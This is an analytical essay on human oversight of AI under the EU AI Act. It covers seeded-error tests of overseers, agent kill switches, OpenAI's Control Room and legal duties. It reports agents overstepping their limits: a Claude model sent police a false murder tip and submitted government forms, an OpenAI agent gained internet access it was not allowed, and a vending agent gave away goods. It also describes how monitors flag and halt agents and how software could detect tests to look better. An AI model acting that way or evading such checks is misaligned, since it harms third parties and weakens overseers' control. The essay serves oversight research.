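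The most concrete proposal comes from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Its guide to Article 14, revised on 10 December 2025, recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems (AESIA, 2025). In this mode the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer analyses how people respond. In one of the guide's examples, a system for granting aid to families suggests an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the suggestion as wrong and enter the correct range.

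AESIA wants deployers to run this test before they use the system, and also as training. The provider would describe the mode in its manuals. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus became law. But the test would provide evidence of how particular people behave when the software is wrong, which a training certificate cannot.

### Two overseers with the same override rate

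These deliberate mistakes are seeded errors, known wrong outputs that a tester places among real ones. Comparing them with a simpler measure, the override rate, shows their value most easily. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. Overseer A catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs. Overseer B reads nothing and changes 4% of all cases at random, perhaps because a manager has said a healthy override rate is about 4%.

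| | No overseer | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors corrected** | 0 | 300 | 20 |
| **Correct outputs changed** | 0 | 95 | 380 |
| **Total overrides** | 0 | 395 | 400 |
| **Wrong decisions left** | 500 | 295 | 860 |

A removes about two-fifths of the wrong decisions, while B ends up with far more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone. Their override rates are 3.95% and 4%, so a regulator could not tell them apart from those rates alone. The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and only A's oversight meets that definition.

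Complaints would not reliably distinguish A from B either. A misses 200 of the software's errors, and an applicant harmed by one of those has the same grievance as an applicant harmed by B. More complaints wouldn't help, because people whose cases A corrected have nothing to complain about. The regulator needs a set of errors chosen regardless of how the overseer handled them.

Now suppose the regulator seeds 50 errors among each overseer's files. A should catch about 30 and B about 2. Chance affects the exact numbers, so the regulator should calculate a margin of error. For A, the usual approximation is

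0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.6 ± 0.136

The 95% confidence interval for A's catch rate is roughly 46% to 74%. For B, who caught 2 out of 50, it is about 0.5% to 14%. These ranges are far apart, so 50 seeded errors are plenty to distinguish a working overseer from someone who overrides at random, though too few to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 50%. The regulator would need about 370 seeded errors to narrow A's margin to five percentage points either way.

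Fifty ordinary cases picked at random would be nearly useless for this purpose. At an error rate of 5%, they would contain only two or three errors on average, and about one sample in 13 would contain none. If A caught two errors out of three, A's true catch rate could be anything from about 9% to 99%. To find 50 natural errors, the regulator would have to take about 1,000 cases and have someone decide each one again. At ten minutes a file, that would take almost 170 hours, or more than 800 if the software's error rate fell to 1%.

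An overseer who rejected every output would catch all 50 seeded errors, so the regulator must also measure how often overseers change correct outputs. It can do this with fairly little effort by sampling real overrides and checking whether each was justified.

| Sample of 50 | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Random cases** | 2 or 3 errors, of which A catches 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 errors, of which B probably catches none |
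| **Overrides** | About 38 justified | 2 or 3 justified |
| **Seeded errors** | About 30 caught | About 2 caught |

Checking overrides would expose B without any seeded errors. But it would also give a good score to a third kind of overseer, who steps in only ten times a year, in the most obvious cases, and is always right. Nearly all of the software's errors would still go uncorrected. The two samples together would detect both unjustified overrides and missed errors.

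### Fake guns in real luggage

For more than twenty years, airports have tested screeners during live work with threat image projection, software that inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message shows whether it was planted. If the screener misses a planted threat, another message reports the miss. The airport can then estimate how often each screener detects threats, which it could not do from real bombs alone because they are too rare.

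The screeners also get feedback, which most overseers of AI systems lack. Because a fake could appear at any time, screeners have a reason to keep looking during a dull shift. Staff who check very reliable software in a benefits office face similar boredom, and planted cases might help there too.

Planting errors can distort the measurement, though, because people are better at finding things that appear often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If 10,000 cases already contain 500 natural errors, adding 50 seeded ones barely changes how often handlers meet an error. If they contain only ten, the same 50 make errors six times as common, and the handlers might perform better than they normally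 do. An office can avoid this by spreading the seeded cases over a longer period, or by planting them permanently, as airports do, so that the higher frequency becomes normal.

A screener's score on projected images also covers only one step of a security check. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Such tests cover the body scanner, the pat-down and the staff's response to an alarm. The equivalent at a benefits office would be to follow a planted case to the end and check whether the handler's correction reaches the payment system.

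### Cheating, and the cost of an honest test

An employer that knows a test is coming can put its best handlers on duty and halve their workload for the week. Handlers may also learn to recognise the planted files, for instance because the applicants have no earlier correspondence. Software makers could cheat too. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A scoring system could similarly show more prominent warnings whenever its forced error mode was on.

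The best protection is for the regulator, or an independent tester, to write the seeded cases, keep the answers and choose the test dates. Whoever writes the cases should replace them often, since handlers who have seen the same ten mistakes will look for those and may overlook others.

But AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could lead to a real error. That restriction is clearly right for one of its own examples, an insulin pump whose doses a doctor must approve, because a deliberately wrong dose could reach the patient if a second safeguard failed. The risk is much smaller at a benefits office that uses invented applicants and blocks their files before any letter or payment goes out. Real applicants would still wait a little longer, because handlers would spend more than eight hours on 50 planted files at ten minutes each.

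Keeping the test separate from live work also has a drawback. Handlers who know they are being tested will probably read every file carefully, so the test shows whether they can catch an error but not whether they would on a Friday afternoon with 80 files left. Working oversight requires both. A regulator can partly address this problem by comparing the logs from the test with those from live work. If handlers spent ten minutes on each file in the test but spend 40 seconds at work, the test results don't show how well they catch errors at work.

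Live tests also involve deceiving employees. An office can reduce the deception by telling handlers that planted cases exist, without saying when they will come. The employer's use of the results matters even more. If a missed case counts against a handler's promotion, the handler has a reason to reject anything doubtful, and applicants with unusual but valid claims will suffer. Reporting results by team would reduce that pressure. It would also suit a regulator, who usually wants to know whether the office's arrangements work rather than whether one person is good at the job.

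### Errors nobody knows to plant

Testers can seed only the kinds of errors they already know about. They can copy errors from successful appeals and past software faults, or alter a real file, for example by removing one of an applicant's two jobs. Handlers may catch 90% of these errors and still miss a kind that nobody has noticed. If the software and the whole office misunderstand a rule about seasonal work in the same way, the tester will probably mark the wrong answer as correct.

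Some errors are not visible in any single file. Each refusal may be defensible even though the software refuses applicants with disabilities more often than others in the same position. A handler who looks at one case at a time can't detect this, and no planted case would test for it. The regulator would have to compare outcomes across groups, then ask who in the office is responsible for making that comparison and what happened the last time that person found a difference. Langer and colleagues caution that even this may not be enough, because a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and a monitoring tool may detect only one kind of unfairness.

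Random cases are useful for finding new kinds of error, even though they are poor for measuring a catch rate. An office could have reviewers decide 200 of them again each year without seeing the software's score or the first decision. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewers would come across about ten mistakes, and the tester could add any unfamiliar kind to the next set of seeded cases. Some reviewers should come from outside the office, because colleagues who learned the rules from the same manual are likely to repeat its mistakes.

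## Does the ability to intervene mean the same for AI agents?

A tester can plant a wrong refusal among a case handler's files because each file ends in a decision that somebody can check. An AI agent carries out a long task through many actions, such as searching, sending messages or changing records, and works out each step as it goes. Its work often has no comparable point at which somebody can check a decision.

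Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked what the staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. The business had lost money by the end of the month. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, an improved version lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A manager might have stopped the fish order, but could easily have approved each discount.

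The same can happen at a benefits office. Suppose an agent collects missing documents by writing to applicants, searching the tax register and sending reminders, and closes an application if nobody replies within 14 days. If it sends every reminder by email, even to people who applied on paper because they have no email, it will close many valid claims, although no single step looks odd by itself.

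### What Article 14 takes for granted

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to monitor a system, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues think this list is naive when applied to agents, because it assumes that people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. But agents can work at superhuman speed and hand tasks to other agents, and people have only a limited understanding of how agents reason.

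They doubt two familiar tools in particular. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur. Somebody has to specify those events in advance, which is hard if the agent works in new situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but that may be impossible once the agent has paid out money or posted a letter.

The argument about kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. A team leader can press a stop button for a reason nobody anticipated, as long as they see what is going on. The argument about rollbacks is stronger, though Article 14 requires the power to reverse outputs only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A provider could largely provide this power by holding the agent's letters for an hour before they go out.

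Irreversible actions may be fairly rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Much of that work was programming, where people can usually undo a change. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would still take about 80 that nobody can reverse.

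Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to many agents. It probably covers the agent that closes benefit claims, but probably not one that answers the office's general email, even though that agent could tell an applicant the wrong deadline. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the company selling an agent often builds it on another company's model. The seller then has to help overseers interpret the agent and detect failures, but the Act doesn't require the model's maker to disclose enough for that. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models classes loss of control as a systemic risk but doesn't cover emergency stops or oversight protocols for agents.

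To intervene in time, somebody has to notice that the agent is doing something wrong, decide to stop it, and succeed in stopping it. Events in 2026 tested all three steps.

### Noticing

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about the case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

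Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the police put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable". Anthropic ran the test itself and could presumably have ended it at any moment, but nobody intervened before the model sent the form. The spam label, which Anthropic did not control, kept the tip from investigators.

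The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic found "minimal real-world impact" in the cases it had identified. This assessment seems fair for the tip, which no detective read, but it can't cover cases Anthropic has yet to find. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

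Hiring more people to watch AI agents would not be enough. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about eight million hours, or more than 4,000 years of full-time work, to read them all.

Software therefore has to detect most problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that monitors test runs for certain dangerous actions. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This happens before anybody at Anthropic knows about the problem, so no human decides whether to intervene. A human then has to find out what happened and whether the classifier was right.

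That job is still oversight, but it covers the monitor as much as the agent. A regulator could test the monitor by planting bad actions in an agent's records and counting how many it flags. Some of the planted cases should consist of steps that are harmless individually. OpenAI has said that monitoring single actions is no longer enough when a model works by itself for hours, days or weeks. A monitor that checked each of the benefits agent's emails separately would find nothing wrong.

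### Deciding

The best data on what people do while an agent works come from programming. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before it changes a file or runs a command, so the user acts as a gate. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Users can also act as a switch, letting the agent proceed without asking and interrupting it when they want to.

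Users move from the first role to the second as they gain experience. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work that follows one message from the user.

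Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, and it is a better sign than if both approvals and interruptions had fallen. But someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set the agent harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked, which is closer to guiding a colleague than to preventing harm.

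Like the override rate in the Polish labour offices, the 93% doesn't show whether users refused the right requests. Programmers also have advantages that few other overseers share, since they know the code, can run it to see whether it works, and can usually restore an earlier version. A case handler who follows an agent's correspondence with 500 applicants can do little of this, so the coding figures probably show oversight of agents under good conditions.

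A law could require a person to approve every action an agent takes, but checking them all would take too much time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical "Secretary Agent" that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If there were 40 messages an hour and she took one minute to check each, she would spend 40 minutes of every hour on approvals and might as well answer the messages herself. She could save time by signing off on them without reading them, as the Cigna doctors did with batches of claims.

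An agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. People then don't have to watch the agent constantly, but this works only when the agent recognises that it should ask, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police without asking anyone first.

Anthropic has since let a classifier take over some of the approvals. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent went further than its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. That may well be better than a tired user who approves nearly everything, but it still leaves some bad decisions for someone else to catch.

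### Stopping

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping the models in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because this software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

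Control Room also fails safely. If it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more output until it is working again. A machine with an ordinary stop button, by contrast, keeps running if the button breaks.

An agent can do a fair amount in thirty-five seconds, even though that is a short time for a person. The table compares Control Room's limit with the time OpenAI needed to stop one of its agents in September. It assumes that an agent takes one action every five seconds and that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the share in Anthropic's data.

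| | Actions by one agent | Actions by 1,000 agents | Irreversible actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **35 seconds** | 7 | 7,000 | 56 |
| **2.5 hours** | 1,800 | 1.8 million | 14,400 |

During training, the agent in September had gained internet access that it was not supposed to have. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Employees had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

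OpenAI had noticed the problem quickly, unlike Anthropic in the Philadelphia case, and the delay came afterwards. In August it had published a rule for such alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It expected teams to pause flagged activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule covered the September run, the team missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours. Control Room would shorten only the last part of such a delay, because its 35 seconds are counted from when a person or a monitor decides to intervene.

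Halting a model's output also doesn't undo the actions it has already taken, and some of them may continue. A program the agent has started may keep running, and a letter in the post will still arrive. Stopping halfway can also cause harm. If the benefits agent suspends a payment to check an address and someone halts the agent before it lifts the suspension, the applicant gets no money. To reach the "safe state" that Article 14 requires, the designer has to make sure a person or another program finishes or reverses these unfinished steps.

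Control Room covers OpenAI's own research, and the company has separate arrangements for shutting down its public services. A benefits office whose agent runs on an outside model has to rely on whatever method its supplier provides for stopping the model. But the office can also cut off the agent's access to the payment system and the mail server, which works no matter who runs the model.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more persuasive about following an agent's behaviour than about halting it. A company can stop an agent within seconds if it has built the means to do so. But no person can read everything a fast agent does, and an overseer who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to stop it.

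### Setting limits before the agent starts

If people can't keep up with an agent while it works, they can do more before and after. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. The principal, the person the agent acts for, first writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values, and specifies in it when the agent must hand a matter back to a human. The agent works within these limits. Afterwards the principal inspects the logs and the agent's justifications for its choices, and revises the agenda for the next run.

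The head of the research group might let her agent arrange meetings and turn down routine invitations, forbid it to mention unpublished results, and have it pass every message from a journalist on to her. She can then read the week's records in one sitting on Friday instead of approving messages all day. If she finds that the agent has turned down a worried student's request as low priority, she can add a rule about students.

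Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machines into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. The more a process is automated, the less monitoring can achieve, so supervisors must put more effort into planning and learning. Managers have long delegated to people this way, setting goals beforehand and assessing performance later. But an employee picks up an organisation's values from colleagues, and a manager can ask whether the employee understands why a task matters. Talking to an AI agent doesn't guarantee that it will behave differently afterwards, so whoever delegates to it has to spell out more.

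This includes broad aims as well as specific prohibitions. A self-driving car may brake for every pedestrian and merge perfectly, yet fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The benefits agent could send each reminder on the right day and still defeat the office's purpose of paying people entitled to benefits.

The Philadelphia test shows how this can go wrong. Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. Leaving out forms looks like a failure of specification. But a false murder tip is arguably destructive, in which case a suitable rule existed and the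 agent did not apply it as Anthropic would have wanted, which would be a failure of translation. On either view, the 81 days were a failure of inspection.

Anthropic could add forms to its list, but the next page might have a chat window, which the list wouldn't cover. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks actions that nobody considered. But it makes the agent less useful, and the principal will feel pressure to lengthen the list each time the agent gets stuck.

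Conditions for handing a matter back to a human have the same weakness that Gardhouse and colleagues found in kill switches, since somebody has to foresee when they should apply. Under the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues propose, people would still step in during a run, and the agenda would determine when. The principal still needs monitoring and a switch for cases the agenda missed.

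### Using control, or designing it?

Whether setting limits counts as using control depends on who sets the limits and whether they later review them. If the supplier ships the benefits agent with a rule against closing claims and the office never looks at the settings, the rule is part of the design. If a team leader considers the office's applicants and decides that the agent may send reminders but not close claims, the team leader has used control over the system, much as a manager does by giving staff an instruction. Baum and Laux would call this an anticipatory switch. If nobody reviews the limit, however, it eventually becomes indistinguishable from a factory setting, even if someone chose it carefully.

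Setting limits is still not the same as deciding an individual case. Under the GDPR guidelines, the person responsible for a decision should consider all the relevant data. A team leader who approved a rule in March has not considered the claim that the agent closes under it in May. The office could let the agent chase documents on general instructions, but closing a claim significantly affects the applicant and would normally need a handler to look at the file. The agenda can provide for this by having the agent prepare the closure and wait for the handler.

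Baum and colleagues say the principal has a duty to set limits on the agent. They also hold the principal strictly answerable for what the agent does afterwards. Because the principal had the chance to take precautions, they must explain and justify the outcome even if they weren't at fault. This is a moral claim, not a rule of liability, and it is fair only to the extent that the precautions were actually available. A team leader who can't restrict the agent's access to the payment system, or who gets logs too long to read, would, like the operators at Three Mile Island, be blamed for an accident they had too little control to prevent.

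The duty therefore has to be split between the provider and the deployer. Only the provider can build permissions that the agent can't exceed and logs that a person can read, and supplying them would be its capability duty. The deployer knows which actions would hurt its applicants, so it should choose the limits, inspect the results and revise the limits when they fail. That is an exercise duty, but it arises weekly or monthly instead of at every decision.

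The AI Act covers the provider's responsibilities for high-risk agents reasonably well, but it covers the deployer's less well. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, but a provider that sells an agent to 300 offices can hardly write each office's limits into a manual. It can tell the offices to set suitable limits, but an office that then accepted every default could argue that it had complied. People who use an agent for their private correspondence are not deployers under the Act, so their protection depends on the provider's default limits.

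## What duties lie between providing a stop button and ordering someone to press it?

A law can let handlers decide when to step in and still place duties on their employer. It can require the employer to give handlers enough time, to stop using the software when errors mount, or to prove that handlers catch mistakes. It can also require that proof before the employer adopts the software, have outsiders check the handlers, or make someone pay for the harm. Each duty addresses a different failure, and most work poorly on their own.

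### Time, caseloads and protection

A resourcing duty would forbid a benefits office from setting a target too high for careful review, such as 100 files a day. It might limit each handler to 40 files a day and bar the office from penalising anyone whose overrides slow the queue. The Platform Work Directive already bars delivery and ride-hailing platforms from penalising staff for overrides. The Polish clerks who hurried and feared their supervisors had neither a limit on files nor protection from penalties.

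Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The word "appropriate" leaves the amount open, which makes this duty harder for an inspector to check than a fixed limit, such as 40 files.

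A resourcing duty, such as a caseload limit, leaves the handler free to decide every case. But a caseload limit caps how many files each person reviews without setting how many must be reviewed in total. An office with ten handlers and 1,000 refusals a day could comply by having them read 400 and letting the software issue the other 600. To prevent this, the law has to tie the limit to a defined set of files that must be reviewed, such as all refusals, which makes the duty close to an exercise duty.

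Time alone doesn't make people attentive either. Faas and colleagues apply a model of good work with five features: stimulation, mastery, agency, relations with others and tolerable demands. A caseload limit ensures only that the demands are tolerable, so a handler with ten files a day and nothing interesting to decide may be no more attentive than the Uber safety driver was.

### Rules that apply when something goes wrong

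A handler who sees one file at a time cannot detect some failures, however much time they have. A triggered duty addresses these failures by requiring the office to act when a stated condition arises. The AI Act's duty to suspend use works this way, but it applies only when the deployer has reason to see a risk. An office that never rechecks its decisions may never have such a reason, so the rule can discourage offices from checking.

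A stricter version would require the office to check for errors. Suppose that each month it must redecide 200 randomly chosen refusals and suspend automated recommendations if at least 16 (8%) prove wrong. If the software's usual error rate is 5%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the check would detect it in the first month about 86% of the time. At ten minutes a file, the work would take about 33 hours a month.

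The rule works less well with a smaller sample. With 50 files and the same 8% limit, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 24% of months. The office could wait for two bad months in a row before suspending, but a real fault would then harm applicants for longer.

The office can organise its work as it likes until it reaches the limit, but after that it has little choice, and the rule may fail. If the office has laid off the staff who could process claims by hand, suspending the software leaves applicants without money, and a manager will look for reasons to say that the errors aren't serious. The law should therefore require a fallback plan, and allow the office to stop the software from refusing claims while still letting it grant them.

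### A required catch rate

A result duty gives the office the most freedom. The law might require its handlers to catch at least 60% of planted errors and to change no more than 1% of correct recommendations. The office could meet these targets by reducing caseloads, hiding the score until the handler has read the file, or sending only doubtful cases to its best people.

Choosing the figure is difficult because a catch rate can fall while decisions improve. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing 50 applicants in 1,000 and handlers catch 40 of these errors, so ten applicants are wrongly refused. The supplier then removes the obvious errors, leaving ten subtle ones, of which handlers catch three. The catch rate has fallen from 80% to 30%, but wrongful refusals have fallen from ten to seven. The law should therefore also limit the number of errors that reach applicants.

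An office with excellent software could meet that second limit without any oversight. This is acceptable if oversight exists to prevent harm, but not if it exists to protect dignity.

In a test of 50 planted errors, an office whose true catch rate is exactly 60% would score below 60% more than two times in five by chance. After a narrow miss, a regulator should therefore test again before imposing a fine.

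### Proof before adoption

Under the duties so far, the office can buy the software first and find out later whether anyone can oversee it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would reverse that order for public bodies. The proposal rests on a survey of 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Green sorted them by the approach they take to oversight:

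| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A nominal human step is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often overrule algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

The count doesn't measure how common each approach is worldwide, because Green found the documents through searches, news and academic literature, and nine of the 20 in the first group are national laws that implement the GDPR. Documents in the third group usually call for overseers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. American judges could already disagree with risk scores, but in several places they often used that power to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing.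 Explanations can also backfire, as they did with the clinicians choosing antidepressants. Both findings are reasons not to rely on a capability duty alone.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff. For example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The software companies blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had estimated the system's error rate at 96%. Green considers the companies and the chief more responsible, because they chose to sell and use such a system.

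The proposed remedy has two stages. In the first, an agency justifies in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Green rules out some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the software is. Whether other uses are justified depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people will work with the algorithm, the agency has to show by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test lay people first, then practitioners. The agency would also plan how to monitor oversight after launch, such as by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval by the public or an elected body. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

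At the benefits office, calculating an amount from a fixed formula takes little discretion, so Green's scheme would allow that step to be mostly automated if the software proved reliable. Deciding whether an applicant had a good reason for leaving a job takes judgment, so a person would do it, using the software only if tests showed that it helped. The office could propose any form of oversight, but it would have to prove that its proposal worked.

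The Allegheny hotline workers resisted wrong scores, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, so Green goes too far in reading the evidence as overwhelmingly against human oversight. These successes are a reason to support the proposal, because an agency whose staff can oversee a system well should be able to show it in a test. In 2021 Green found no policy that required such tests before adoption, and the Spanish guide that now recommends them isn't binding.

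The tests would have the usual limits of laboratory experiments, and a software update could make their results outdated. Councillors may struggle to judge an experiment, and a majority may approve software that treats an unpopular group badly. This model fits public bodies best, because a bank has no council to approve its software.

### Who checks the overseers?

Johann Laux accepts Green's demand for evidence but warns that a written justification can suggest more certainty about fairness than anyone has. Deaths and injuries are easy to count, but people disagree about what a fair decision is. Laux proposes applying "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory, to people who oversee AI. Democracies earn trust partly by distrusting their officials, through elections, courts and the separation of powers.

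Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision as it is made, from second-degree overseers, who review or correct it afterwards. The case handler is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor is a second-degree one. Either may lack the necessary skill or have reasons to do the job badly. For example, a handler may want to clear the queue, and an auditor may want the office to hire them again.

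Six principles are meant to counter these problems. Public bodies would justify their arrangements with evidence, rotate auditors, and have groups make important decisions. No single oversight body would hold too much power, people affected could complain or sue, and the public could see how well overseers perform. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar structure with three layers. One person corrects single outputs, another looks for faults across many cases, and a third enforces the rules.

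For the benefits office, this could mean that reviewers from another city recheck a sample of refusals and publish what they find. The office would still run its daily work, but outsiders would assess it. This fixes a weakness in the monthly check described above, in which the office grades itself and so has an interest in finding only 15 errors.

Laux admits that the principles conflict. A rotating auditor is harder to capture but may leave just after learning how the software works. The principles should improve overseers' incentives but are less certain to improve their competence. Extra checkers can also make the first person careless, as happened when people shared responsibility for watching an automated system.

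Laux also thinks the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches should have a third member, because two people gain little from pooling their judgments. That is right for a majority vote, but under the Act one person's doubt is enough to stop anyone from acting on a match.

### Giving people jobs they do well

Most of these duties assume that a person's main job is to find the software's mistakes. Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, doubts that this is the best use of people. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she thinks people are not great at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected the "ear" they are entitled to. Fink, who published a chapter on Article 14 in May 2026, distinguishes roles focused on output, process and accountability. In her view, oversight works best when someone defines its goal in advance and matches it to a task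 people can do.

The benefits office might leave accuracy to specialists who test the software on many files. A case handler would speak to each applicant before a refusal, and the head of the office would be responsible for the whole arrangement. The conversation could reveal facts missing from the data, and a good explanation of the decision is valuable in itself. In Leiden University's *Creating space for dignity and empathy* (2024), Fink argues that giving reasons can help a person feel seen or heard, as well as enabling them to appeal.

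Such a hearing has a partial legal basis. Leiden University's *Melanie Fink Presents on 'Good Administration in the Age of AI'* (2025) describes Fink's argument that the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can fill gaps in the GDPR and the AI Act. However, Article 41 applies to the EU's own institutions, so an applicant at a city office would rely mainly on national law.

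The interviews in Poland's labour offices showed that listening to applicants doesn't by itself change a decision. The handler therefore needs authority to act on what the applicant says, and the office needs somebody else to look for errors that no applicant would mention. Fink warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to reduce other safeguards, and the EDPS adds that human involvement should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

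### Making someone pay

Liability can leave the office entirely free to decide how to avoid errors, if the city has to compensate everyone it wrongly refuses, whether or not a handler read the file. But the incentive is weak if few applicants claim. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an applicant €3,000 and 5% of those affected claim, which is the share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal. Each error then costs the city €150 on average. If the software is wrong in 5% of refusals and a handler catches 80% of errors, the handler has to review an average of 25 refusals to find one error. That takes just over four hours and costs €167 at €40 an hour. The city would therefore save money by leaving the errors alone, even though an error costs the applicant about 18 times as much as it would cost the city to find it.

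Larger payments could make up for rare claims. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a provider's contractual promise to pay if its human fallback fails. For customers to recover their losses on average, the payment L must be at least the loss v divided by the probability θ that they can establish the failure:

L ≥ v / θ

If customers have a 5% chance of establishing a failure, the provider would have to promise €60,000 for a loss of €3,000, or 20 times the loss. The provider must also be able to afford that payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. Bauer estimates that English courts have enforced a multiple of about four, and expects American and Austrian courts to allow only compensation. At four times the loss, the promise works only if customers can establish at least one in four failures.

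Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that neither customers nor regulators can directly observe whether people are able to override a provider's system, so the provider can certify that ability only by making such a promise. That view is too pessimistic, because planted errors offer another way to observe it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, puts pressure on providers in particular because it makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Compliance with mandatory safety requirements can also affect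 whether a product counts as defective. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a medical device with an override that doesn't work could therefore be easier to challenge in court.

The directive helps the refused applicant much less. It covers only listed types of damage, which according to the European Parliament include injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover lost money. An applicant who lost €3,000 would have no claim under it, although one who developed a diagnosed illness might, if they could link the illness to a defect. Because the directive is aimed at those who make and supply the product, it strengthens the ability to intervene but does not give the office a reason to have anyone read files.

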